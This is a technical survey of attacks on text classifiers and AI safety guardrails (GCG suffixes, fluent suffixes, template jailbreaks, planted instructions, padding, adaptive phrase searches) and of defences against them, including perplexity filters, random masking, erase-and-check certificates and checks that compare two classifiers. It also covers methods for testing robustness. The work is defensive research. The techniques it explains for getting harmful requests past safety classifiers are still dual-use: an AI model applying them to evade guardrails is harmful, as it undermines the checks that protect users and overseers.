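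Reusing a suffix reduces the computation per success much more, as it did for the universal suffixes against Jev. Running GCG for 100 steps on ten texts at once takes 131,000 forward passes. If the resulting suffix works on 43% of new texts, as those suffixes did, the search averages about 30 forward passes per success after 10,000 texts, compared with 13,100 for a separate search on each text. Random suffixes are probably less reusable, because they often succeed only on texts that were already close to the threshold.

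An attacker can also optimise a suffix on one model and use it against another. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes on Qwen2.5-0.5B and tried them on Qwen3-8B. The suffixes succeeded on 15% of requests in one benchmark and 6% in another. Success rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so a longer search on the small model would probably not have helped.

Searching on the small model can save computation even at a low success rate, because a forward pass takes about a sixteenth as much computation as on the large model. At a 15% success rate, the attacker needs 6.7 searches per success, which together take less than half the computation of one search of the same length on the large model. At 6%, the saving disappears. The comparison assumes that searches on the large model always succeed and that the attacker doesn't mind which requests get through. If the attacker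 needs one particular request to get through, the 85% failure rate matters more than the saving in computation.

Template attacks rely the most on reused work. The 22.8 TFLOPs for Qwen2.5-7B cover applying the templates and checking the answers, but not the earlier human work of discovering which templates work on chatbots. Once someone has published that work, every later attacker can use it without repeating it, just as a spammer can use a ready-made list of good words. Defenders can read it too, and a template that appears in their training data may stop working for all attackers at once.

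## Can a defence exploit the fact that a text was optimised?

A defence can exploit optimisation if the search that produced the text leaves a trace. Optimised text is often improbable as language, its effect may vanish after a few random edits, and it may fool only the classifier used in the search. Defences that detect these traces can often be added to an existing classifier, whereas adversarial training changes the classifier's weights. But attackers can avoid some of the traces, and ordinary text sometimes shows them too.

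### Improbable wording

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts a whole text. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives the standard formula for a text of *n* tokens:

perplexity = exp [−(1/*n*) Σ log P(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁)]

If a language model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20. A perplexity filter flags any text whose perplexity is above a threshold. GCG's gibberish suffixes should have very high perplexity.

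Because the perplexity formula averages over tokens, a short suffix may have little effect on the perplexity of a long text. Suppose the average negative log-probability is 3 for 500 ordinary tokens and 10 for 25 suffix tokens. The suffix raises the perplexity of the whole text only from 20 to 28, but a ten-token window inside the suffix has a perplexity of about 22,000. *LatentBreak* (2025) describes this problem with a template and suffix of about these lengths, and tests filters that use the highest perplexity found in any window.

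In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on 20-token GCG suffixes for five chatbots. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of harmful requests without suffixes. The plain filter caught at least 99% of the attacks on every model, and the filter with ten-token windows caught practically all.

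The plain filter also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed filter flagged 9%. The rates ranged from 2% to 16% depending on the model. If one request in a thousand is an attack, a 9% false positive rate produces roughly 90 false alarms for every attack caught. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest passing suspicious requests on to other defences instead of rejecting them.

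False alarms are common because a simple spelling mistake can sharply raise perplexity. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under the language model GPT-2. Changing "good" to "bad" raises the perplexity to 237, but misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises it to 1,045.

A perplexity filter detects improbable text, whether or not it was optimised. Ten random tokens are as improbable as ten tokens from GCG, so the filter should flag both and let through optimised text that reads well.

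### Fluent attacks

The attacker can add perplexity to the loss, to search for text that both evades the classifier and has likely wording. When Jain and colleagues tried this with GCG, the two aims conflicted. With a weight of 0.1 on perplexity, the suffixes almost always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At that weight, the attack succeeded about as often as the harmful requests did with no suffix. Shortening the suffixes from twenty tokens to ten helped the attacker somewhat, raising the success rate against the chatbot from 32% to 52% and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%.

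That difficulty came from the search algorithm, and other algorithms soon produced fluent suffixes that worked. *AutoDAN* (2023) reports suffixes with a perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for normal requests. A filter had to flag more than 90% of normal requests to bring the attack's success rate below 60%. In *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025), the median perplexity was 23 for fluent suffixes and 29,885 for GCG's. BEAST's more readable suffixes also weaken this trace.

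Documents that attackers plant for search systems show the same pattern:

- *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020) examined texts written to make a model judge them similar to unrelated ones. A threshold could remove the nonsensical versions with almost no false positives, but with fluent versions it discarded about 85% to 90% of the real text in two datasets.
- *Someone Hid It* (2026) found that an attack raised the perplexity of every document it altered. Even so, most of them stayed below the hundred most improbable documents in collections of around 50,000.
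- *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) compared attacked and clean passages in pairs. The attacked passage had the higher perplexity in 55% of pairs on one set of questions and 76% on another, but in only 20% on financial questions, where attacked passages were more fluent than real ones.

Reversing the filter to catch unusually fluent text would not help in the financial case, because it would remove the most readable legitimate passages first.

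*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a perplexity filter on Gemini 2.0 against instructions planted in text that the model read. Three automated attacks that took no account of the filter still succeeded 65%, 98% and almost 100% of the time. When the researchers adapted the attacks to the filter, the rates were between 62% and 75%. Two of the adapted attacks did worse than the originals, which an attacker could have used instead.

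### Why random edits can undo an attack

An attacker who wants to save words or queries stops as soon as the text passes, which leaves the score just below the threshold. In the earlier linear example with a margin of 1.0, eleven words with a weight of −0.1 each were enough. Deleting any one of them brings the score back to the threshold, and the filter flags the message again. With twenty such words, the message would still pass after nine deletions, so an attacker can protect it against random edits by adding more text.

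In a transformer, the added tokens may also depend on one another. GCG chooses each token to work with the rest of the suffix, so removing one can weaken the others. For example, none of the suffixes that fooled Jev still did so after their tokens were shuffled.

The defender does not know which words the attacker changed, but can edit words at random. Suppose the attacker changed 4 words in a text of 40 and needs all of them. If the defender makes copies of the text and masks 12 random words in each, replacing them with blanks, all 4 changed words remain in only 22% of the copies.

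The classifier can still misjudge a single randomly edited copy, so the defender classifies many copies and takes a majority vote. If each copy has a 60% chance of being classified correctly, a vote over 101 copies is right about 98% of the time, but if the chance is 40%, the vote is wrong about 98% of the time. Voting therefore helps only if the edits disrupt the attack more than they disrupt the evidence in the original text.

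### Voting over masked copies

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, trained a classifier on masked texts and classified each input by a vote over its predictions on 100 masked copies. They masked 90% of the words in news articles and 30% in film review sentences. On the film reviews, they also used a language model to mask improbable words more often, which combines fragility with the first trace. The table shows accuracy under two attacks that replace words and one, DeepWordBug, that misspells them.

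| Attack | News, no defence | News, vote | Film reviews, no defence | Film reviews, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 15.8% | 55.1% | 5.4% | 23.4% |
| BERT-Attack | 26.7% | 41.1% | 6.2% | 22.8% |
| DeepWordBug | 33.0% | 57.5% | 17.0% | 41.7% |

Accuracy on unattacked texts fell by about three to six points. A classifier can still identify a news article's topic after heavy masking because many of the words point to it. The sentiment of a short review may depend on one word, and a masked copy without that word is of little use. When Zeng and colleagues masked 90% of the words in film reviews, accuracy fell to 49.6%, which is no better than guessing.

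Some of the improvement may come from the vote itself. On news articles attacked with TextFooler, accuracy was 55.1% with a vote and 42.7% when the copies' scores were averaged. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a vote can mislead a greedy search that relies on small changes in the score. If so, the attack fails because it cannot measure its progress, and a different search might do better.

The defender also has to run the classifier 100 times on every text, including the harmless ones.

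Random edits seemed to work even better in *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models* (Swenor and Kalita, 2022). Swenor and Kalita split each film review into sentences, made seven copies of every sentence, and made five random changes to each copy by correcting spelling, substituting a synonym or dropping a word. A vote over all the copies raised accuracy from 0–44% to 77–83% under six of seven attacks. Accuracy without an attack was 80%.

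The experiment does not show how much of this recovery came from the random edits. Voting sentence by sentence might have weakened attacks designed for whole reviews even without the edits, and Swenor and Kalita report no control that tests this. Under one attack, accuracy fell from 79% with seven copies per sentence to 50% with ten, although more copies should make a vote steadier. They also reused texts from attacks on an undefended model, so they did not test an attacker who knew about the defence.

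### A guarantee against appended text

The evidence for an empirical defence comes from the attacks tried on it, whereas a certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation of a stated kind and size can change the verdict. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) provides such a proof for a simple procedure called erase-and-check.

The defender runs a classifier on the full text, then on versions without the last token, the last two tokens, and so on up to the last *d*. The procedure flags the text if the classifier flags any version. The guarantee follows in four steps:

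1. Suppose the classifier flags the original text *P*.
2. The attacker appends a suffix of *m* tokens, where *m* is at most *d*.
3. Erasing the last *m* tokens gives back *P*, so *P* is one of the versions that the defender checks.
4. The classifier flags *P*, so the procedure flags the attacked text.

The proof applies equally to random, informed and optimised suffixes. It assumes that the classifier already flags *P*, that the attacker leaves *P* intact and adds text only at the end, and that the suffix has no more than *d* tokens. It also assumes that the classifier gives the same result every time it is run on *P*. If the results vary, the procedure is at least as likely to flag the attacked text as the classifier is to flag *P*.

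The certified detection rate is therefore the classifier's detection rate on unattacked harmful texts. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, this rate was 92% for the language model Llama 2 and 100% for DistilBERT, a small version of BERT that they had trained for the task. The 100% figure is based on only 120 requests, all from the same collection as the training data.

This guarantee makes false alarms on harmless text more likely, because every shortened version is another chance for one. For example, "How do I kill a process in Linux?" looks worse when cut to "How do I kill a". With up to 20 tokens erased, the procedure still classified 97% of safe requests correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT, which had seen shortened safe requests in training. ChatGPT wrote the safe requests, so real traffic might contain harder cases.

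The defender can also cover text added elsewhere by erasing more combinations, but their number grows quickly. For a received text of 100 tokens, the counts are:

| Additions covered | Shortened versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 20 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,810 |
| Up to 3 separate tokens anywhere | 166,750 |

With up to six separate tokens, DistilBERT took an average of 28 seconds per request, even though the requests were short. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who pads the end of a text with more than *d* tokens, or one who rewrites the request, regardless of length.

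### Faster checks without the guarantee

Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions. GCG suffixes of 20 tokens had reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero. The random checks restored it to more than 90% and took less than 0.03 seconds per request.

This result is good evidence that the suffix is fragile. Only one of the 20 shortened versions is the original request, and a 30% sample includes it 30% of the time. Most detections must therefore have come from versions with part of the suffix still attached, so removing some of its tokens was often enough to stop the suffix working.

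A greedy variant repeatedly deletes the token whose removal raises the harm score most. It detected more than 94% of the attacked requests within nine deletions and misclassified fewer than 4% of safe requests. A variant that uses gradients to choose the deletions detected only 76%. All these tests used suffixes that targeted the plain classifier, so the results provide little evidence about attacks designed for the faster checks.

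### A guarantee from random masking

Random masking can also support a certificate. Suppose the attacker replaces *d* words in a text of *h* words, and each masked copy keeps *k* words. A copy that keeps none of the replaced words is identical to a copy of the original text. The share of copies that keep at least one of them is

Δ = 1 − C(*h* − *d*, *k*) / C(*h*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Even if the attack changes the verdict on every one of those copies, the vote for the correct class falls by at most Δ. If the correct class had a share *p* of the vote before the attack, it keeps its majority whenever

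*p* − Δ > 0.5

If each masked copy keeps 4 words of a 40-word text, replacing one word affects 10% of the copies, so *p* must exceed 60% for a guarantee. Replacing five words affects 43%, so *p* must exceed 93%. Replacing seven affects 55%, and no guarantee is possible. The defender can only estimate *p*, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. Zeng and colleagues used 95%, which took 5,000 masked copies per text.

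The paper reports certifying more than half of news texts against any five replaced words and more than half of film reviews against any two. On film reviews, this lowered accuracy to between 81% and 83%, from 92.4% with light masking. The true guarantees may be one word smaller. A single replaced word stays visible in most copies unless the defender masks more than half the text, yet the paper reports one certified word on film reviews with only 20% masked. The published algorithm adds one to its count after each successful check and then returns that count, which would explain the discrepancy. The paper's formula also multiplies Δ by a factor estimated from randomly chosen positions, whereas an attacker chooses positions deliberately.

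The masking certificate covers any replacement word, including a misspelling. An earlier method, *SAFER* (2020), substitutes random synonyms and needs a known list of the synonyms an attacker might use. Neither covers added words. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes tokens at random instead of masking them, so its certificate can cover insertions and deletions. If the defender deletes each token with probability *q*, a fraction *q*^*m* of the copies lose all *m* tokens of a suffix. The simplest argument requires *q*^*m* to exceed one half, which for a ten-token suffix means deleting more than 93% of the text. Erase-and-check covers the same suffix with ten shortened versions because it relies on the suffix being at the end.

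Researchers are still extending these methods. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank documents, and *CluCERT* (2025) replaces masked words with similar ones before the vote.

### Asking a second classifier

An attack tuned to one classifier may not change another's verdict. The targeted classifier's own scores may give no useful warning, because it scores a successful evasion like safe text. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports this problem for 22 successful attacks on a safety classifier based on DeBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. A monitor that watched only this classifier's scores missed the attacks in 38 of 40 runs.

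Leong then ran GCG on 100 prompts, adding a 20-token suffix to each. Afterwards DeBERTa scored 49 of them as safe, including two it had already scored as safe before the attack, so GCG flipped 47.

A second classifier, Llama Guard 3, scored the same 49 texts. Leong measured disagreement as the absolute difference between the two scores, which both range from 0 to 1, and flagged a text if the difference exceeded the 95th percentile for clean inputs. As a control, Leong appended 20 random tokens to the same prompts.

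| Suffix | Texts that raised an alarm | Mean score difference |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 37 of 49 (75.5%) | 0.784 |
| Random tokens | 6 of 49 (12.2%) | 0.213 |

Both suffixes are twenty tokens of gibberish in the same position after the same prompts, so the difference in alarms comes from how GCG chose its tokens. A perplexity filter could not distinguish the two. With only 49 texts, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 62% to 85%.

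The control measures disagreement between models, not the change in DeBERTa's score. A difference of 0.75 could arise because DeBERTa's score fell from 0.95 to 0.05 while Llama Guard's stayed at 0.80, or because DeBERTa's fell from 0.60 to 0.20 while Llama Guard's rose from 0.75 to 0.95. For the same reason, 6 of 49 is not the success rate of random suffixes, which would be how often they moved DeBERTa's score across its threshold.

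The comparison also starts from texts that DeBERTa classified as safe after GCG, while the random suffixes did not have to pass any such test. If a random suffix fooled DeBERTa alone, the two classifiers would disagree and the alarm could also go off. The alarm detects an evasion that works on only one of the models, and optimisation is the usual way to produce one.

Other comparisons support this explanation. Leong tested all six pairs of four classifiers. GCG produced significantly more disagreement than random tokens in the three pairs that included DeBERTa, but the difference was not significant in the other three. In a separate test, none of 50 suffixes that had flipped DeBERTa flipped Llama Guard.

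The second classifier can have the same architecture as the first. Text-Moderation, which shares DeBERTa's architecture but has a different training history, flagged 46 of the 49 texts. Together, Text-Moderation and Llama Guard caught 48, and adding a third classifier did not increase that number. Each extra classifier can also add false alarms. If two classifiers each flag 5% of clean texts, together they can flag anywhere from 5% to 10%, and Leong did not adjust the thresholds to compensate.

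General-purpose language models also worked, with a simpler rule that raised an alarm when the language model scored a text as unsafe and DeBERTa scored it as safe. GPT-4o mini caught 41 of the 49 and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 1,000 benign prompts, at about three cents per thousand calls. GPT-5.1 caught 46 and wrongly flagged 0.6%. The suffixes hardly changed the language models' scores on average, so their scores probably reflected the harmful request itself. When the prompts were in Spanish, GPT-4o mini caught only 31 of the 49.

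Disagreement gives no warning about a text that both classifiers miss. An attacker who accounts for the second classifier can therefore weaken this defence.

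## How should a detector's robustness be tested?

In a sound test, the tester fixes the detector's threshold at a stated false positive rate, attacks only texts the detector already flags, and compares the attack with random text of the same length in the same place. The tester also has to search hard for attacks that work, because a weak attack makes any detector look robust.

### The steps of a test

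*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) begins with the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. Unless the tester states these, no experiment can contradict the claim that a detector is robust. For example, a test of a spam detector against senders who cannot see the model differs greatly from a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision.

In an invented example, a tester wants to know how well a phishing detector resists ten added tokens:

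1. Run the detector on 10,000 legitimate emails and set the threshold so that it flags 100 of them, a false positive rate of 1%.
2. Run it on 500 phishing emails. It flags 400, and the tester attacks only these, because the other 100 pass without an attack.
3. Submit the 400 emails again unchanged, to find out how many pass because the detector's output varies.
4. Append ten random tokens to each email, first once and then with repeated tries.
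5. Search for the best ten tokens to append, with as many queries as the random control had tries.
6. Check every email that passes, and count the attack as a failure if the changed email would no longer work as phishing.

| Text submitted | Passed, of 400 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 (1%) | 0.4–2.5% |
| One random string | 12 (3%) | 1.7–5.2% |
| Up to 100 random strings | 40 (10%) | 7.4–13.3% |
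| Search with 100 queries | 60 (15%) | 11.8–18.8% |
| Up to 1,000 random strings | 48 (12%) | 9.2–15.6% |
| Search with 1,000 queries | 180 (45%) | 40.2–49.9% |

With 100 queries, the search does only slightly better than guessing, and the intervals overlap. With 1,000, it gets almost four times as many emails through. A tester who stopped at 100 queries might have concluded that optimisation hardly matters.

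Rankings of detectors can also depend on the attacker's budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measured the robustness of image classifiers at many perturbation sizes, whereas a standard benchmark uses one. On one dataset, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking when the size changed. Plotting attack success against the budget avoids this problem, whether the budget is measured in words, queries or, as in the risk-compute curves described earlier, computation.

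Setting the threshold requires many legitimate texts. If a detector flags 1 of 100 legitimate texts, the 95% interval for its false positive rate is 0.2% to 5.4%. If it flags 100 of 10,000, the interval is 0.8% to 1.2%.

### No successes in 100 trials

Suppose a tester appends one random string to each of 100 flagged texts, and none of them passes. If the true success rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^100. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

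(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3.0%

If *n* trials produce no successes, the upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3/*n*, so it takes about 3,000 trials to show that the rate is below 0.1%. The trials must also be independent. Testing ten strings on each of ten texts provides less information than testing one string on each of 100 texts, because some texts are easier to flip than others.

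The 3% bound applies to a single random string on texts like these, not to repeated tries. If every text had a 3% chance of passing per try, at least one of 100 tries on the same text would succeed 95% of the time.

The bound doesn't apply to optimised attacks, which search for the rare strings that random draws miss. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker might find it by searching.

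If an attack fails in all 100 attempts, two common methods give a confidence interval from 0% to 0% for its success rate, as if the tester had proved that the attack never works. The normal approximation takes the measured rate plus or minus about two standard errors, and the standard error calculated from 0 successes in 100 attempts is zero. The bootstrap draws new samples from the results, and samples drawn from 100 failures can contain only failures.

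Simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) showed that the problem extends beyond zero counts. With 100 data points, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which the table above uses. For 0 out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. Its upper limit is above 3.0% mainly because the interval is two-sided, which leaves only a nominal 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

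### The same attacks on eight systems

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, tested eight systems with one harness: Jev, five general-purpose language models from the GPT and GLM families, and two open classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. The tasks were to moderate requests, detect planted instructions, choose an AI agent's next action and recognise phishing. Every system tested on a task received the same attacked texts, usually 100 per condition, and the same rules turned outputs into decisions. They counted an attack as successful only if it got a harmful text past a system that had flagged the text before the attack.

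They first submitted clean texts from two of the tasks twice more to measure how often the systems changed their verdicts. On moderation, Jev changed 1.0% of its decisions and the language models changed 4.8% to 8.6%. On phishing, Jev changed none and the language models changed 1.5% to 5.2%. An attack that succeeds 5% of the time may therefore have no effect on a system that changes 8% of its verdicts without an attack.

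Li and colleagues found that adding a claim of a legitimate purpose got 6% of flagged requests past OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They call the effect small but real because its interval excludes zero, but the same model changed 7.5% of its verdicts without any attack, which casts doubt on that conclusion. The two rates are not strictly comparable, since the 7.5% includes harmless texts and changes in both directions. Submitting only the flagged texts again, as in step 3 above, would give a direct comparison.

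Jev also flagged more harmless requests than the language models did (27% against 9% to 17%), so its good results on moderation may partly reflect a stricter threshold. Setting a threshold to produce a particular false positive rate can also fail. Li and colleagues set Prompt Guard 2's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on clean texts, which should have flagged 1% of them. It flagged 4% to 5%, because many clean texts had the same score.

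A tester must check that an altered text still does what the attacker wants. In the strongest attack on moderation, for example, an added sentence narrowed each harmful request to a general explanation, and 56% of the requests that GPT-6 Astra had flagged then passed, compared with 9% for Jev. Li and colleagues point out that passing such a request is not necessarily a mistake, since an answer might cause little harm. They did not check what a chatbot would have written in reply, so the 56% may include many texts that no longer served the attacker.

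Success rates also leave out the texts that a system misses without an attack. Jev flagged only 62 of 100 phishing emails. The strongest attack, which added false claims that earlier checks had approved the email, got 18 of those 62 through and left 44 flagged. That 29% success rate doesn't count the 38 emails Jev had already missed. The three GLM models flagged 77 to 81 emails and lost 8% to 11% of those under attack, which left roughly 69 to 75 flagged.

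### Benign filler and adaptive search

Li and colleagues padded harmful requests with 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of benign text. On each of the six systems tested, at most 5% of the flagged requests then passed, which is within the language models' ordinary variation. Wikipedia filler had a much larger effect on the moderation models described earlier.

Padding should matter most for requests near the threshold, and the test contained very few of these, so the result does not show that padding is harmless. Only 5 of the 79 harmful requests that Jev had flagged lay within 0.2 of the threshold. Li and colleagues added a second set of prompts that they expected to be closer, but Jev scored these an average of 0.87 above the threshold, compared with 0.71 for the first set. They therefore call the result inconclusive.

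Another test used an adaptive search, which added stock phrases to a request one at a time and kept those that made the request look less harmful. The search could use up to eight queries per request. Out of 50 requests per system, it got 5 past Jev and 11 past GPT-6 Astra.

The Wilson intervals for these rates are 4% to 21% and 13% to 35%. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 17% of the time if the two systems were equally robust. When the attacker saw only decisions, the search succeeded on 4 requests against Jev and 14 against GPT-6 Astra. A gap at least that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, but the phrases came mostly from attacks on language models, which gave Jev an advantage.

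Eight queries are also very few. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 2,000 per document when they searched for individual suffixes against Jev, so the low counts here are weak evidence of what a longer search would find.

### Falling scores and changed verdicts

A test should report how far an attack lowers scores separately from how often it gets texts past the detector, because the average fall in score is a poor guide to evasion. Suppose 100 flagged texts each score 0.5 above the detector's threshold. An attack that lowers every score by 0.1 gets none of them past the detector, while one that lowers ten scores by 1.0 and leaves the rest unchanged gets ten past, even though the average fall is 0.1 in both cases.

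Li and colleagues tested Jev and the language models on choosing an AI agent's next action. Planted instructions raised Jev's average probability for the attacker's choice by 0.064, more than four times the largest rise for any language model. By that measure Jev looked the most vulnerable, but no system made the attacker's choice in more than 1% of cases, and their decisions showed no meaningful difference.

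Changes in score can also be noise. When Li and colleagues repeated clean requests, Jev's severity score changed 75% of the time, but its decision changed only 1.0% of the time. Scores are still useful for planning the next test. If an attack consistently removes 80% of the margin, and repeating clean texts produces no similar drop, a longer search has a good chance of removing the rest.

### Public and novel prompts

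A detector may do well on a test because its developers trained it on the same or similar texts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models, classifiers that screen requests to a chatbot, on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as business or research. All nine models in the published comparison were less accurate on the new prompts, and Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%.

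Some of these drops are misleading because the two sets contain different proportions of harmful and harmless prompts. The public set has 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the novel set has 135 and 10. A model that lets nearly every prompt pass gets the harmless ones right, so its accuracy is higher on the public set even if it detects harm equally well in both.

Young also reports each model's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts, so we can estimate how many harmful prompts the model caught in each set. The ranges below cover every possible result on the ten harmless novel prompts.

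| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, novel | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard caught far fewer of the novel attacks. Llama Guard 3 caught about as many as before, and its 26-point drop in accuracy comes almost entirely from the different mixture.

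Granite Guardian's figures depend on how the tester counts outputs without a clear verdict. The model classified 12.5% of harmful prompts as safe and had an accuracy of 49.9% on them, so more than a third of its outputs apparently said neither "safe" nor "harmful". In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the request instead of classifying it. A deployed system that blocked every request without a clear verdict would stop many more attacks than one that blocked only the requests the model classified as harmful.

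Young suggests that models with large drops may have overfitted to public benchmarks or trained on them, but notes that the data cannot prove this. The novel prompts may also be harder, or their labels more debatable. In one, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access a vendor database, which a real vendor might also ask. The novel set is small, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Young also did not optimise the prompts against any of the models, so even a high score on them would be weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who can send queries.

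### When a failed search looks like robustness

An optimised attack uses the detector's scores or gradients to guide its search. If small changes to a text produce no useful change in them, the search can fail even though successful attacks exist, a problem researchers call gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on it. They adapted their attacks to get around the masking and broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

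In a text classifier, extreme confidence is enough to cause it. For two classes whose raw outputs, called logits, differ by *g*, softmax gives the favoured class the probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*/*T*))

The temperature *T* is normally 1. Changing it alters the probabilities but never the verdict, because the same class stays ahead. If deleting one word lowers *g* from 4 to 3, the probability at *T* = 1 falls from 0.982 to 0.953, and the attacker learns that the word matters. At *T* = 0.1, both probabilities are above 0.9999999999999, so an attacker who receives rounded scores sees no change.

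In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested this with DeBERTa on short film reviews. Under the word-replacement attack TextFooler, the ordinary classifier's accuracy was 17.8%. Lowering its temperature raised its accuracy under attack to 54.4%, although the classifier gave every text the same label as before.

To undo the effect, they chose the temperature at which the probabilities best fit a set of labelled clean texts. They then attacked a copy of the classifier rescaled with that temperature and submitted the resulting texts to the overconfident classifier, whose accuracy fell back to 17.8%.

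Developers can produce this effect by accident. One adversarial training method appeared to raise accuracy under TextFooler to 56.5%, but accuracy was 18.4% after the same correction. Raina and colleagues also found that training at a high temperature raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.8%, a smaller improvement that remained after the correction.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

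- A single gradient step works better than a repeated search.
- An attack without gradients works better than one with full access to the model.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds successful attacks that a gradient search misses.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

Masking, like a bias towards positive verdicts, could therefore explain why random suffixes beat a gradient-guided search on the adversarially trained classifier discussed earlier. Separate results for negative and positive reviews would help to tell the two explanations apart.

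*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of quantum attention models, requires such checks for any robustness claim. For example, the gradient attack must beat a random perturbation and succeed with a very large budget. But in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that a defence may mask its gradients without showing any of the five signs. A tester should therefore also run attacks that use only the detector's scores or only its verdicts, and attacks optimised on another model.

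### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

A fixed test runs the same attacks on every detector, whereas an adaptive attacker studies the defence and designs an attack for it. Against the alarm that compares two classifiers' scores, for example, an adaptive attacker would look for a suffix that lowers both. Carlini and colleagues argue that testers should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. They let the defender keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and queries cannot reveal it, such as random choices the defence makes afresh for each text. They consider resistance to existing attacks that have not been adapted to the defence a bare minimum, because researchers developed those attacks against older defences.

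Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that language-model defences with near-zero reported failure rates failed under adaptive attack.

Fixed tests remain useful for regression checks, which show whether an update has made a known attack work again. They are easy to repeat, and because the texts stay the same, any change in the results must come from the detector or its random variation. An adaptive search finds different texts each time, and its success also depends on the tester's skill. With fixed tests, the tester still needs to know how often the detector's verdicts change between identical runs. If 8% change, eight changed verdicts out of 100 after an update are no evidence of a regression.

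A fixed test can also model attackers with little access. It closely matches someone who copies a published attack, sends it once and never learns whether it passed. An operator might use it to estimate how much of today's low-effort spam a filter will stop. Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence that real attackers prefer simple tactics suggests that this is worth measuring. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, but they are concerned with claims that a defence is robust, and the operator's estimate is a more modest claim.

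Testers need to update the collection of attacks regularly, because attackers change their methods and developers may train on the old texts. Even with new texts, an attack success rate of zero shows only that these attacks, or others like them, rarely work on this version of the detector at this threshold.
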